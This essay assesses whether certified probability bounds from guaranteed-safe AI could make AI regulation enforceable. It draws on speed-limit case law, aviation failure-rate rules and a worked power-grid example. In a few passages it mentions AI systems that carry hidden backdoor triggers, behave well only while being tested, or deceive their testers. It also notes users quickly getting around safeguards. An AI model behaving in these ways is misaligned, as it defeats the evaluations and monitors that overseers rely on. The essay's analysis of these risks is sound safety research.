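# Quantitative Safety Guarantees as a Standard for Enforcing AI Regulation

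## What a quantitative guarantee is and what makes a rule enforceable

A quantitative safety guarantee is a justified upper limit on the probability that a system violates a stated safety requirement, under stated assumptions. A group of AI researchers hopes to produce such limits for AI systems. Part of the appeal is that a regulator could write the limit into a rule and then check whether a system meets it. Whether this would work depends partly on what makes a rule enforceable, a question for lawyers and regulators, and partly on what a mathematical guarantee establishes about a machine, a question for computer scientists.

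A law requiring developers to make their AI systems "reasonably safe" would win wide agreement but settle few disputes, because a developer and a regulator could honestly disagree about what it requires. Montana's basic speed rule had the same problem in 1996. It set no numerical limit and required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". That March, a patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour on a dry, nearly empty road, then gave him a ticket. Two juries convicted him. On appeal, the judges asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been lawful there, and he said he could not give a number. About 190 officers were on the road, each using their own judgment, with no guidelines on what speed was too fast. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down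 the speed provision as too vague.

The statute listed the relevant factors (traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the width and surface of the road, the view ahead) but did not specify how to weigh them against each other. The judges observed that working out a safe speed from sight distances and stopping distances is normally a job for highway engineers, who do it in advance and post the answer on a sign. Within a year Montana's interstates had a limit of 75 miles per hour, as Deseret News reported in *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*. The case concerned a criminal offence, and courts accept vaguer language in civil regulation. But a vague civil rule is still hard to enforce, because the regulator has to win an argument about what the words mean before it can address what the company did.

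### Three kinds of rule

A *design standard* prescribes a particular technology or construction. Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, gives the example of a requirement to install a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme. An inspector can check compliance just by looking at the sign.

A *performance standard* fixes the result and leaves the method open. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a summary of a workshop of officials and academics, gives the example of a railway that must keep vegetation at least three feet from the track. The railway may mow, spray or pave. A looser version of the rule says the vegetation must not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility". That is also a performance standard, but it has the same problem as Montana's rule. Regulating results is not enough to make a rule enforceable, and the first version is enforceable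 mainly because it specifies a distance.

A *management-based rule* requires a company to assess and manage its own risks but doesn't specify the result it must achieve. American food companies, unless exempt, must carry out a written hazard analysis and a preventive control plan, according to Michigan State University's *HACCP and Other Regulatory Approaches to Prevention of Foodborne Diseases* (HACCP is the food industry's method of hazard analysis). Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that this approach can suit industries where firms differ widely and regulators struggle to monitor their output. The drawback is that it's unclear what counts as good management. An inspector can confirm that a plan exists but may learn little about the food itself.

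Real rules often mix these. The US Federal Railroad Administration prescribes a type of crash-absorbing design for train cars and sets how much of the impact the cars must absorb in tests.

A legal limit on the probability that an AI system causes harm would be a numerical performance standard, but compliance would be hard to measure. A smokestack monitor measures emissions continuously, so its readings show any violation. A company can't measure the frequency of a rare catastrophe this way and has to predict it from a model. One participant in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarise feared "legitimate self-delusion" among firms that build and interpret such models themselves.

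### What enforcement requires

Coglianese and Nash note that a performance standard can work only if the agency is able to specify, measure and monitor performance. Under American air-pollution law, a federal permit limit must be enforceable in practice as well as in law. *Crossroads for Federal Enforcement* lists several elements of enforceability, including specific applicability, reporting to the permitting authority, technically accurate limits and compliance monitoring.

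An enforceable rule meets five conditions. The rule must state a threshold. The parties must accept a way of measuring compliance, preferably before a dispute arises. The regulator must have access to the evidence, including evidence that only the company holds. An identifiable party must be responsible for a breach, and a sanction must follow. A speed limit of 75 miles per hour easily meets all five: the number is on the sign, courts accept radar gun readings, the car is on a public road, the driver has a licence, and the fine is on a schedule.

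With AI, even the threshold is easy to get wrong. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which proposes that developers must show their risks fall below limits a regulator sets, gives illustrative ceilings of 1 in 100,000 for a global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It doesn't specify whether these apply per year, per model or over the lifetime of a company. Those are very different demands, and a defendant would naturally choose the most convenient. Responsibility is also harder to assign than on a road, since one firm may train a model, another may build a product on it, and a customer may connect that product to tools neither firm has seen. A quantitative guarantee helps with the threshold, the measurement and the evidence, but not with responsibility or the sanction.

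### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that aim at such guarantees. Under their Definition 3.1, a guaranteed-safe system is one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The definition sets three criteria:

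- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

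To see how the parts fit together, suppose a small neural network uses a level sensor to decide once an hour whether to run the pump that fills a water tank.

The *safety specification* is a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they may be. Here, the probability that the tank overflows in a year must be at most 1 in 10,000.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. In this example, the pump adds at most 15 percent of the tank's capacity in an hour, and people may draw off any amount of water, or none. The sensor misreads in any given hour with probability at most 1 in 100,000. An automatic valve, which should cut the inflow when the tank is nearly full, fails with probability at most 1 in 1,000, independently of the sensor. Formally, a world model takes a state (the water level) and an action (pump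 on or off) and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because for some quantities, such as water use, the modeller knows the range of possible values but not their probabilities. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set.

The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. It first shows that the network switches the pump off for every reading above 80 percent, including readings nobody has tested. So if the sensor is working, a tank that starts below 95 percent stays below it, however little water people use. An overflow requires a misreading and a failed valve in the same hour, which has a probability of at most 1 in 100 million. The chance of at least one overflow in a year cannot exceed the sum of the chances for its 8,760 hours, which is at most 8,760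 in 100 million, or about 0.9 in 10,000. The system therefore passes.

A regulator can examine this argument by checking its assumptions, without knowing how the network works inside. Suppose the sensor and the valve turn out to share a power supply. One fault could then disable both, so the factor of 1 in 1,000 no longer applies, and the annual bound rises from about 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 11.

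The verifier may also produce a *proof certificate*, a record of its reasoning that another party can check by machine. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the plan for a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes the programme as focused on tooling and cybersecurity. The plan calls for certificates that can be checked by an algorithm simple enough for people to verify by hand. An untrusted AI system can then do the hard work of finding the proof. This gives developer and regulator an accepted way of measuring in a fairly strong sense, because both can run the same checker on the same file. A valid certificate does not establish that the world model is true, and Dalrymple leaves that question to teams of human auditors.

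### Reading a specification for harm

An overflow is easy to define. For harm to people, Dalrymple offers this example of a specification:

E ω∼Ω ( ∃v:V  Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

In words:

- **ω∼Ω** is one draw of everything the model leaves to chance, such as the weather, a broken part or who is standing where.
- **WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)** is the course of events, given that draw, when the AI controller occupies the control slot S.
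- **WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)** is the course of events under the same draw when the controller does nothing.
- **∃v:V Harmed(v)… ∧ ¬Harmed(v)…** means that at least one person v, among all the people V, comes to harm with the AI in control and would have escaped harm had it done nothing.
- **E(…) < 10⁻⁴** is an average over all the draws. The statement in brackets counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, so its average is a probability, and that probability must stay below 1 in 10,000.

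Comparing the two runs makes this a *counterfactual* probability, so accidents that would have happened anyway do not count against the AI. That seems fair for many machines, but it works badly where doing nothing is itself dangerous. One application the ARIA plan names is balancing an electricity grid. A grid controller that does nothing may well black out cities, so almost no injury that a blackout would also have caused would count against a poor controller. A regulator would do better to compare the AI with the existing operators.

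The formula also treats one sprained wrist and a thousand deaths as the same event, since it registers only whether somebody was harmed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that societal risk curves avoid this by setting a permitted yearly frequency for adverse events of each size. "Harmed" also still needs a definition. They propose, roughly, that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and an alternative would have led to a better outcome. They call this a starting point and concede that building it into a model of a complex world would be very hard.

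### What a verifier can establish

Verifiers differ in how much they can show. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates filled in at random for wider coverage, with current automated evaluations |
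| 4 | An automated search for failures that picks new inputs in light of the system's responses |
| 5 | The same search, with a view of the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Eventual full coverage combined with the search of internal states, starting where trouble is likeliest |
| 8 | As level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
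| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including the case of a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only levels 8, 9 and 10 count as strong guarantees in their view. Up to level 5, the verifier searches for failures, but if it finds none, nobody knows how many it missed. At levels 6 and 7, the search would eventually cover every input, but nobody can tell how much it has covered after, say, a week of computing. Level 8 adds a measure of that coverage. Level 10 improves on level 9 less than it appears to, at least for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no person could read.

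Definition 3.1 is looser than this because it also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", the kind that levels 6 and 7 offer. That may be sensible for a research agenda, but a regulator needs a number at the time of inspection, so a legal rule would have to require level 8 or above. The rule would also have to consider the world model and the specification, which Dalrymple and colleagues grade on separate scales. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom of the world model scale, and even a flawless level 9 proof about one would apply only to the simulator, not necessarily to the real world.

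The same figure can also express different claims. If the tank's controller runs for 10,000 simulated hours without an overflow, the result is a *test score*, a fact about those 10,000 hours. Inferring a failure rate from them gives an *estimate*, which is only as reliable as the assumption that those hours are a fair sample of the future. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. The inference to future miles fails if other motorists start to drive more aggressively around such cars.

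A *sound upper bound* is a number that the true probability cannot exceed within the world model, and it does not rest on a sample of the system's behaviour. Dalrymple contrasts such a bound, which has to hold for every starting condition in an infinite family, with evaluations of language models, which average the unsafe answers over a finite set of questions. A *proof of zero probability* is the limiting case, and it is easy to mistake for a guarantee about the real system. If the tank's model had assumed a perfect sensor, the verifier would have proved that the tank can never overflow, even though the real tank, with its imperfect sensor, still could.

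The effect of errors in the world model can be calculated. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if a system provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the system will meet its specification in the real world over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the tank's model is wrong in one hour out of a million, which would be very good, the formula gives about 0.991 over 8,760 hours. That leaves room for a failure probability of nearly 0.9 percent, some 87 times the 1 in 10,000 that the specification allows. A rule that set a strict bound but required no evidence about the model would limit only the smaller part of the risk.

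## The argument that certified bounds would give regulators a bar to mandate

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI write mostly about engineering. They make the case for regulation in passing, in a position paper, a podcast interview and the plans of a research programme. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Testing finds faults in an AI system but puts no limit on the faults it misses. Dalrymple and colleagues hold this view, as does their co-author Yoshua Bengio in a separate essay.
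2. If developers have to state a system's risk as a number, society can decide what number it will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues say so directly.
3. Explicit assumptions and checkable certificates let regulators and rivals challenge a safety claim without trusting the developer. Dalrymple and colleagues argue this too, and two of the co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, have defended it in an interview.
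4. Once a certified system works, industry can no longer plead that the rule is impossible to meet. None of these people says this outright. It is an implied premise, and ARIA's plans for its Safeguarded AI programme come closest to stating it.

Premises 1 to 3 are reasons a regulator would want a rule that includes a certified bound, and premise 4 is about how such a rule might be adopted despite opposition from the companies that would have to obey it.

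### What testing leaves open

Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Testing can also miss deliberately hidden faults. A person with access to a model's training can plant a trigger that makes it misbehave, and cryptography can make that trigger extremely hard to find for anyone who doesn't already know it. Dalrymple adds that customers also build programs that call a model repeatedly and feed its answers back to it, and the number of such arrangements grows even faster than the number of possible questions.

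In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that a failed test proves there is a problem, but a system may pass only because the testers looked in the wrong place, or because it recognised the test and behaved well until it ended. He still wants the law to require tests, but proposes adding a certified bound.

Premise 1 is too strong as stated, however. Testing can produce a bound if future conditions resemble those of the test, which may be a reasonable assumption for a narrow machine in a stable setting. Dalrymple and colleagues accept it for a self-driving car that stays in the conditions where it was tested. They doubt that it will keep holding for more capable systems, partly because such systems may deceive their testers and partly because their use will change the world.

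They also point to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, they report, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. This is decent evidence that theory can achieve what trial and error did not. But people know both rates because they counted fallen bridges. Nobody can wait to count catastrophes, so people would have to rely on the theory without that evidence.

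### A number that society can set

Dalrymple and colleagues write that society can "mandate a clear level of safety" when the law requires developers to supply quantitative assessments. They suggest stating that level as a societal risk curve. For an electricity network, the curve might allow a power cut to 10,000 homes once in ten years, a cut to a million homes once in 1,000 years and a national blackout once in 10,000 years. The developer would have to show that its system stays under the curve for harms of every size. They argue that the burden of proof should fall on the developer above some threshold of risk or capability, so a regulator could refuse permission for lack of adequate evidence, without having to find a fault in the system.

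A curve like this separates the political question of whether one national blackout in 10,000 years is tolerable from the technical question of whether a given controller meets that limit. People tend to treat these as one question, but citizens with no technical training can have a view on the first. A company that reports only that its product passed an internal safety review has answered both at once, and outsiders can't tell which answer they disagree with.

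The supporters have less to offer on how society should choose the number. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Ammann warned against treating democratic deliberation as adding up fixed preferences, because people change their minds when they hear their neighbours' reasons. ARIA is funding research on how groups could bargain over acceptable risk, and lists this among the open challenges in the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis, which Ammann wrote as the programme's new director. Legislatures do settle such questions, often crudely, so the gap doesn't defeat the argument. But premise 2 is only that a clear limit is possible, and a clear limit can be far too lax.

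### Claims that outsiders can challenge

Dalrymple and colleagues note that in other safety-critical industries, a developer has to set out every assumption behind its risk figure, and the regulator can reject any it finds unacceptable. They want the same for AI, and they compare the certificates to the inspections that helped countries ratify nuclear treaties. The inspections let countries that did not trust each other check what the others were doing.

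On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann described the alternative to certified bounds, in which a large laboratory announces that it has built an extremely capable AI and solved the safety problem, and asks everyone to trust it. Outsiders don't know whether it has built what it claims, whether the safety work succeeded or whether anyone considered their interests. If the laboratory published its world model and specification, and used a verifier simple enough for others to understand, outsiders could check for themselves.

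The host, Nathan Labenz, then asked whether this could be a framework for government regulation. He imagined an external standard that would leave companies free to innovate within it, let them keep more of their trade secrets and perhaps shield them from liability when things went wrong. "I think so," Ammann answered, "or at least there's like hope for that." She said a company would have to share only what is relevant to meeting the standard and working with other systems. She compared this to car safety checks, which let a car onto an Italian motorway but leave the maker free to choose its shape and colour. Goldhaber thought this was a good way to pitch the idea to industry, as a middle course between letting companies do as they like and shutting AI development down. Neither guest addressed liability.

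The promise about trade secrets is hard to reconcile with premise 3, because rivals can't challenge assumptions they can't read. But publishing an electricity company's world model would show an attacker which lines and substations matter most. The revision of Dalrymple's thesis mentions one possible answer, the *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. A developer might use one to keep its neural network secret while publishing the world model and the specification. Hiding the world model as well would protect the grid, but then only the regulator or its appointees could object to its assumptions.

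Ammann raises a more basic difficulty in the same document. Someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in use. If a company retrains its network a week after certification, its certificate is still valid, but only for a network it no longer runs. Ammann also writes that a proof is valuable only to the extent that parties are willing to act on it. A certificate that no regulator has agreed to recognise doesn't help a company in a dispute.

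### The plea that the rule cannot be met

Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that most people in the field consider quantitative guarantees "either impossible or impracticable", and he designed the ARIA programme to prove them wrong. Each of its three original parts was meant to answer one objection. Some say nobody can specify real-world safety formally, so the first part would build tools that let experts on power grids or epidemics write such specifications. Others say a provably safe system could never compete, so the second would train a controller, in simulation, that had certified bounds and also outperformed uncertified ones. The third would have an organisation rely on such a system in its daily operations, to answer those who say no one would use one.

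All of this concerns researchers and investors, and Dalrymple does not say that a regulator could impose the standard. The revision of Dalrymple's thesis comes a little closer. Under the heading "discursive impact", Ammann hopes that deployed systems with quantitative guarantees will change what people who work on governance and technical standards believe is achievable. In the interview she argued instead that businesses would want certified systems because their own clients demand reliability. The argument that nobody could call the standard impossible once a system met it is an inference from these remarks, but a natural one, since regulators in other fields have made devices compulsory after someone built one that worked.

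The inference holds only for similar products. If one grid controller were certified, other companies that make grid controllers could no longer claim that certification is infeasible. A company that sells a chatbot could still correctly say that nobody has certified a system like its own.

Another objection is that compliance costs too much. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the costs of their approach would fall over time. A developer has to rerun a thorough set of tests for every new model it trains, but once somebody has written a good world model and specification for, say, a power grid, developers can reuse them for the next controller. This seems right for controllers of the same grid, but reuse helps much less when each new system has new uses, because the world model then has to cover those uses too.

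The programme's director has since come to expect ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the capabilities that the programme's machine-learning part was supposed to develop, as he explained in an interview (ARIA, 2025). So ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to the tools. The applications now begin with cybersecurity, and the revision of Dalrymple's thesis postpones energy and transport until the tools mature. That may well be a better use of the money, but the first evidence for premise 4 is now likely to come from software, and a grid regulator will have to wait longer for an example to cite.

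### A model of the race

Even a rule that companies could meet might fail if those who ignored it gained a decisive advantage. The danger is greatest between countries, because no common authority can punish a country that cheats. Dalrymple used simple game theory to ask when two competitors would voluntarily stay on the safe path.

Each player, which might be a state or a company, chooses between mainstream AI and a safe path on which it uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. A player that wins the race with mainstream AI and no accident scores 1, while an accident gives everyone 0. If both players make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A player that takes the safe path against a mainstream rival will almost certainly lose, and then keeps only part of the value. A player that loses to a safe rival gives up at most 1 percent of the value,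 because Dalrymple assumes a safe winner would share the benefits.

The safe path takes T years. During that time it yields only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn, and after that the restriction ends. Because the players care less about distant income, Dalrymple discounts the future at 5.33 percent a year, the main US interest rate when he was writing. The share of the full value that the safe path keeps is then

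α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ), where γ = 1/1.0533.

The first term is the value of everything after year T, and the second is the reduced income before it. Dalrymple marks three points on his chart, and the formula gives a value for each:

| Point on the chart | Years needed (T) | Income meanwhile (α₀) | Share of value kept (α) | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people see the safe path now | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
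| How they would see it after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| What would then actually be true | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | Stag hunt |

To see where these games come from, suppose mainstream AI has Dalrymple's even odds of an accident and, for simplicity, the safe path has none. If your rival takes the safe path and you don't, you win the race but face a 50 percent chance of disaster, so your expected payoff is 0.5. If you take the safe path too, your expected payoff is α. Cooperation is therefore stable when α is above 0.5, because it is then a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

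If safe systems earn 5 percent of the unconstrained value in the meantime, α stays above 0.5 for a little over 14 years. That is close to Dalrymple's conditions, a path of less than 15 years and an income of more than 5 percent. When α is somewhat lower, the players are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where both would be better off on the safe path but each gains by abandoning it. When α is 0.23, they are in *deadlock*, where neither wants the agreement because each can expect at least 0.25 from racing, even if the loser keeps nothing.

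A *stag hunt* is more hopeful, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best if the other hunter does too, and hunting hares is best if he doesn't. Hunting hares corresponds to racing, so racing is still an equilibrium, and each player needs assurance that the other will cooperate. Certificates that both sides can check might provide that assurance, which connects this model to premise 3, although the model leaves out how the players would learn what the other is doing.

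The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the players think mainstream AI is. For a player who puts the chance of an accident at 10 percent, abandoning the safe path is worth 0.9, and the same calculation allows a delay of only about two years. Dalrymple ran a similar check on his own model and found that it became a prisoner's dilemma when accidents were unlikely. So the model gives little reassurance about the players who worry least, whom a regulator would most need to restrain. Within one country, the law can lower the 0.9 by punishing defection. According to the revision of Dalrymple's thesis, timely international agreement on this way of working has become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

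### A certificate for a power grid

Suppose a regulator requires any AI controller of a regional electricity grid to keep the yearly probability of a blackout below 1 in 10,000. It defines a blackout as the loss of supply to more than 100,000 homes for more than an hour. A company seeks approval for a neural network that sets each power station's output every hour.

The company's world model contains the equations for power flow, the failure rates of lines and generators, and a range for demand. The verifier proves that, in this model, the probability of a blackout over a year is at most 1 in 20,000. The regulator runs the proof checker, which confirms that the certificate is valid. The certified bound is half the maximum probability the law allows.

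A consumer group then reads the model and notices that the highest demand it allows comes from the last ten winters, although the winter twenty years ago was colder. The company has to widen the range and prove its bound again, or explain why such a winter can't return. This is how supporters of premise 3 intend it to work. If the company had submitted only test results, the group would have had to guess which winters the tests covered.

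But the group can object only to errors it notices. For the errors it misses, the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues gives the same poor result as it did for the water tank. If the model is wrong in one hour out of a million, model error alone can contribute up to 0.0087 to the yearly risk, about 87 times the legal limit. The 1 in 20,000 from the proof adds little to this, so the company can honestly claim only that the yearly risk is at most about 1 in 114.

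That figure is an upper bound, because it counts every error in the model as a blackout. Most errors would do no damage, so the true risk might be a small fraction of the bound. But the regulator asked for a guarantee, and the company can't subtract the harmless errors without evidence of how many there are.

The company could not easily do better, because staying within the limit would require a model that is wrong in no more than one hour in 20,000 years. Even the original figure of one hour in a million means one error in about 114 years, and no grid has 114 years of records from anything like its present equipment. An hourly rate is also a poor measure of errors caused by a false assumption, because those errors aren't independent from hour to hour. If the model wrongly assumes that wind farms stay connected when the voltage dips, it is wrong from the first day, but the mistake won't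 show until a bad enough storm arrives.

### Whether the guarantee only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests software on randomly generated inputs. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said of the guaranteed-safe approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because the developer still has to convince everyone that the world model matches the real world. He would rather the developer spent that time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

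The grid example largely supports him. More than 99 percent of the risk that the company has to declare comes from the model, and the proof does not reduce that part. Andrew Dickson, another critic, makes a similar point about the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. He writes that engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that it would land.

Ammann quotes Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and accepts that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect. She replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right at both 20 and 49 degrees. She calls such a model a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more.

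This is a substantial answer, because it changes what counts as an error. A grid model that predicts demand of exactly 40 gigawatts will be wrong almost every hour, while one that allows anything from 20 to 60 will hardly ever be wrong. But the verifier must then show that the controller copes with the whole range, and a controller that could manage any likely day may fail that test. If the model allows every circuit breaker to open at once, it includes blackouts that no controller could prevent. The company therefore has to rule some events out, and each exclusion is an assumption about the real world that could be wrong.

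Bengio has proposed a way to make those bets less arbitrary. Several theories may fit the past data but give different predictions, so he and his co-authors estimate harm using the most cautious theory that is still plausible. Suppose three models of the grid put the chance that a certain switching plan causes a blackout at 1 in 50,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000. If the data have not ruled out the third, the system uses 1 in 2,000 and rejects the plan. The system calculates the risk before each action, so the estimate can adapt to circumstances, but a regulator would have to set a limit for single actions rather than for a year. So far the supporting experiments use toy settings. Bengio lists unsolved problems, including how to avoid wild overestimates of harm and how to correct for errors in the neural network that would do the estimating. The method also assumes that the true theory, or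 one close to it, is among those the system considers.

Ammann's other main defence is to watch the system while it runs. A *runtime monitor* compares what happens with what the model allows, and hands control to a simpler, more cautious backup if the two diverge. She describes a design in which the advanced controller may act only while the backup could still return the system to safety. The proof then needs to cover only the next few steps, and it is easier to model the next few hours correctly than to model months ahead.

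For the grid, the monitor would have to catch about 99.4 percent of the model's errors in time, with a backup that never failed, to bring the total down to 1 in 10,000. That is demanding, but engineers could test the monitor by staging several hundred faults in a simulator and counting how many it missed. The count would cover only the faults they had thought of, and some failures on a real grid spread in seconds, perhaps before any backup could act. Even so, a regulator could at least examine the monitor's catch rate, whereas nobody could check a claim about 20,000 years.

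Both *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that their approach at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it applies to threat modelling as well, but it's a better argument for funding the research than for licensing a product. A funder has to compare approaches, so it's enough that the others are no better, whereas a regulator has to decide whether to believe the particular number in an application. However, threat modelling alone would give the regulator reasons but no threshold, which would bring back the kind of dispute that Montana had over its speed rule.

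How far the problem moves depends largely on what the specification requires. Hatfield-Dodds ridicules a proposal to require proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is safe for humans, which he says would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest rule, that a machine should provably be unable to make certain pathogens. A machine that compared each order with a list of forbidden sequences could come close to meeting this rule with hardly any model of the human body. The rule would miss a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed, but an inspector could check nearly everything it depends on.

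## Evidence from industries regulated by a failure rate

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have worked with maximum probabilities of disaster for decades, so their experience is a fair test of whether such a number can be enforced. The two best-known figures, for airliners and reactor cores, are not legal limits. A less famous Dutch figure is a legal limit, but it depends on a calculation method the government prescribes.

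### One in a billion flight hours

American law requires that any failure of an airliner's systems that would kill several people be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's August 2024 rule (FAA, 2024) defines an extremely improbable failure in words, as one that nobody expects to happen during the total operational life of all aircraft of the same type.

The well-known figure of one in a billion per flight hour appears only in guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which came out three days after the rule. The guidance has no legal force, and a manufacturer may propose another way of showing that its aircraft meets the rule. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses matching terms in its own guidance, titled "Acceptable Means of Compliance".

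The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed that the systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways and gave each an equal share of the target, or one per billion flight hours.

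The International Federation of Airworthiness gives much the same derivation and reports that EASA plans to apply the figure to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities. These air taxis would then have to meet a number based on rough estimates for a supersonic jet. The FAA defends keeping the figure by arguing that aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe in service.

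The number is reasonably consistent with the legal phrase. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours will log 60 million hours. If a particular failure has a probability of one in a billion per hour, the chance that it ever occurs in the fleet is about 6 percent, so it is fair to say that nobody expects it.

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. If experience indicates that a failure can occur, the FAA will not accept a calculation showing it to be extremely improbable. The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure causes a catastrophe, normally even if that failure is improbable. The FAA exempted evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because emergencies differ too much for it to find a way to calculate the probability. It asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

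### How a fault tree produces the number

Engineers can't confirm a rate of one in a billion by flying the aircraft and waiting for failures, so they calculate it, often with a *fault tree*. They start from the disaster and work down to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities within each combination, provided the failures are independent, and then add up the results.

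One FAA example covers seven combinations of failures on a two-and-a-half-hour flight. In one combination, the first part fails at a rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, so it has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during the flight. The second part has a hidden fault that arises at a rate of 4 in a million per hour and can go unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, so its probability is 4 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in a billion chance of both during the flight. All seven combinations add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the guideline.

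Yet this design fails. Under a much less famous limit in the rule itself, the hidden faults that could combine in this way with any one active failure must have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The hidden fault in the example is four times too likely. Checking the part every 250 hours would bring it down to the limit, but the example has another defect that more frequent checks would not fix. So aviation law does include a binding probability, but manufacturers can support it with ordinary failure records and inspection schedules.

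A fault tree also depends on how engineers classify each failure, and the FAA accepts that this step is "necessarily qualitative". If engineers call a failure "major" instead of "catastrophic", the guideline allows it to be 10,000 times as frequent. The classification often depends on what the pilots will do. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the crew can recognise the problem and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume they deal with it correctly.

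A calculation can be correct and still use the wrong limit, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified the unintended activation of MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, as "major", on the assumption that pilots would respond promptly. The crews of two aircraft faced several alerts at once and lost control, and 346 people died. No verifier would find such an error if the specification contained it.

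### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can count how many valves wear out and fail in a million hours, but software doesn't wear out. An error in software causes the same mistake whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise, and nobody may know what those circumstances are until then. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) therefore left software out of its probability methods, on the ground that it was not feasible to assess how many errors, or what kinds, remained after development and testing.

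Backup computers don't solve this, because three computers running the same program may all make the same mistake at the same time. Exhaustive testing doesn't solve it either. The FAA now notes that for complex systems it may be impossible even to determine all the states a test would have to cover.

Instead, the FAA relies on *development assurance*, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished program. More dangerous functions need more rigorous work. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American aviation standards body. It defines five levels:

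| Worst effect of a failure | Guideline for its probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 |

The objectives include tracing every requirement to the code that implements it. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. An inspector can check the records of this work. But meeting the objectives does not establish that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, even though the guideline for a catastrophic failure is 100 times stricter than the guideline for a hazardous one.

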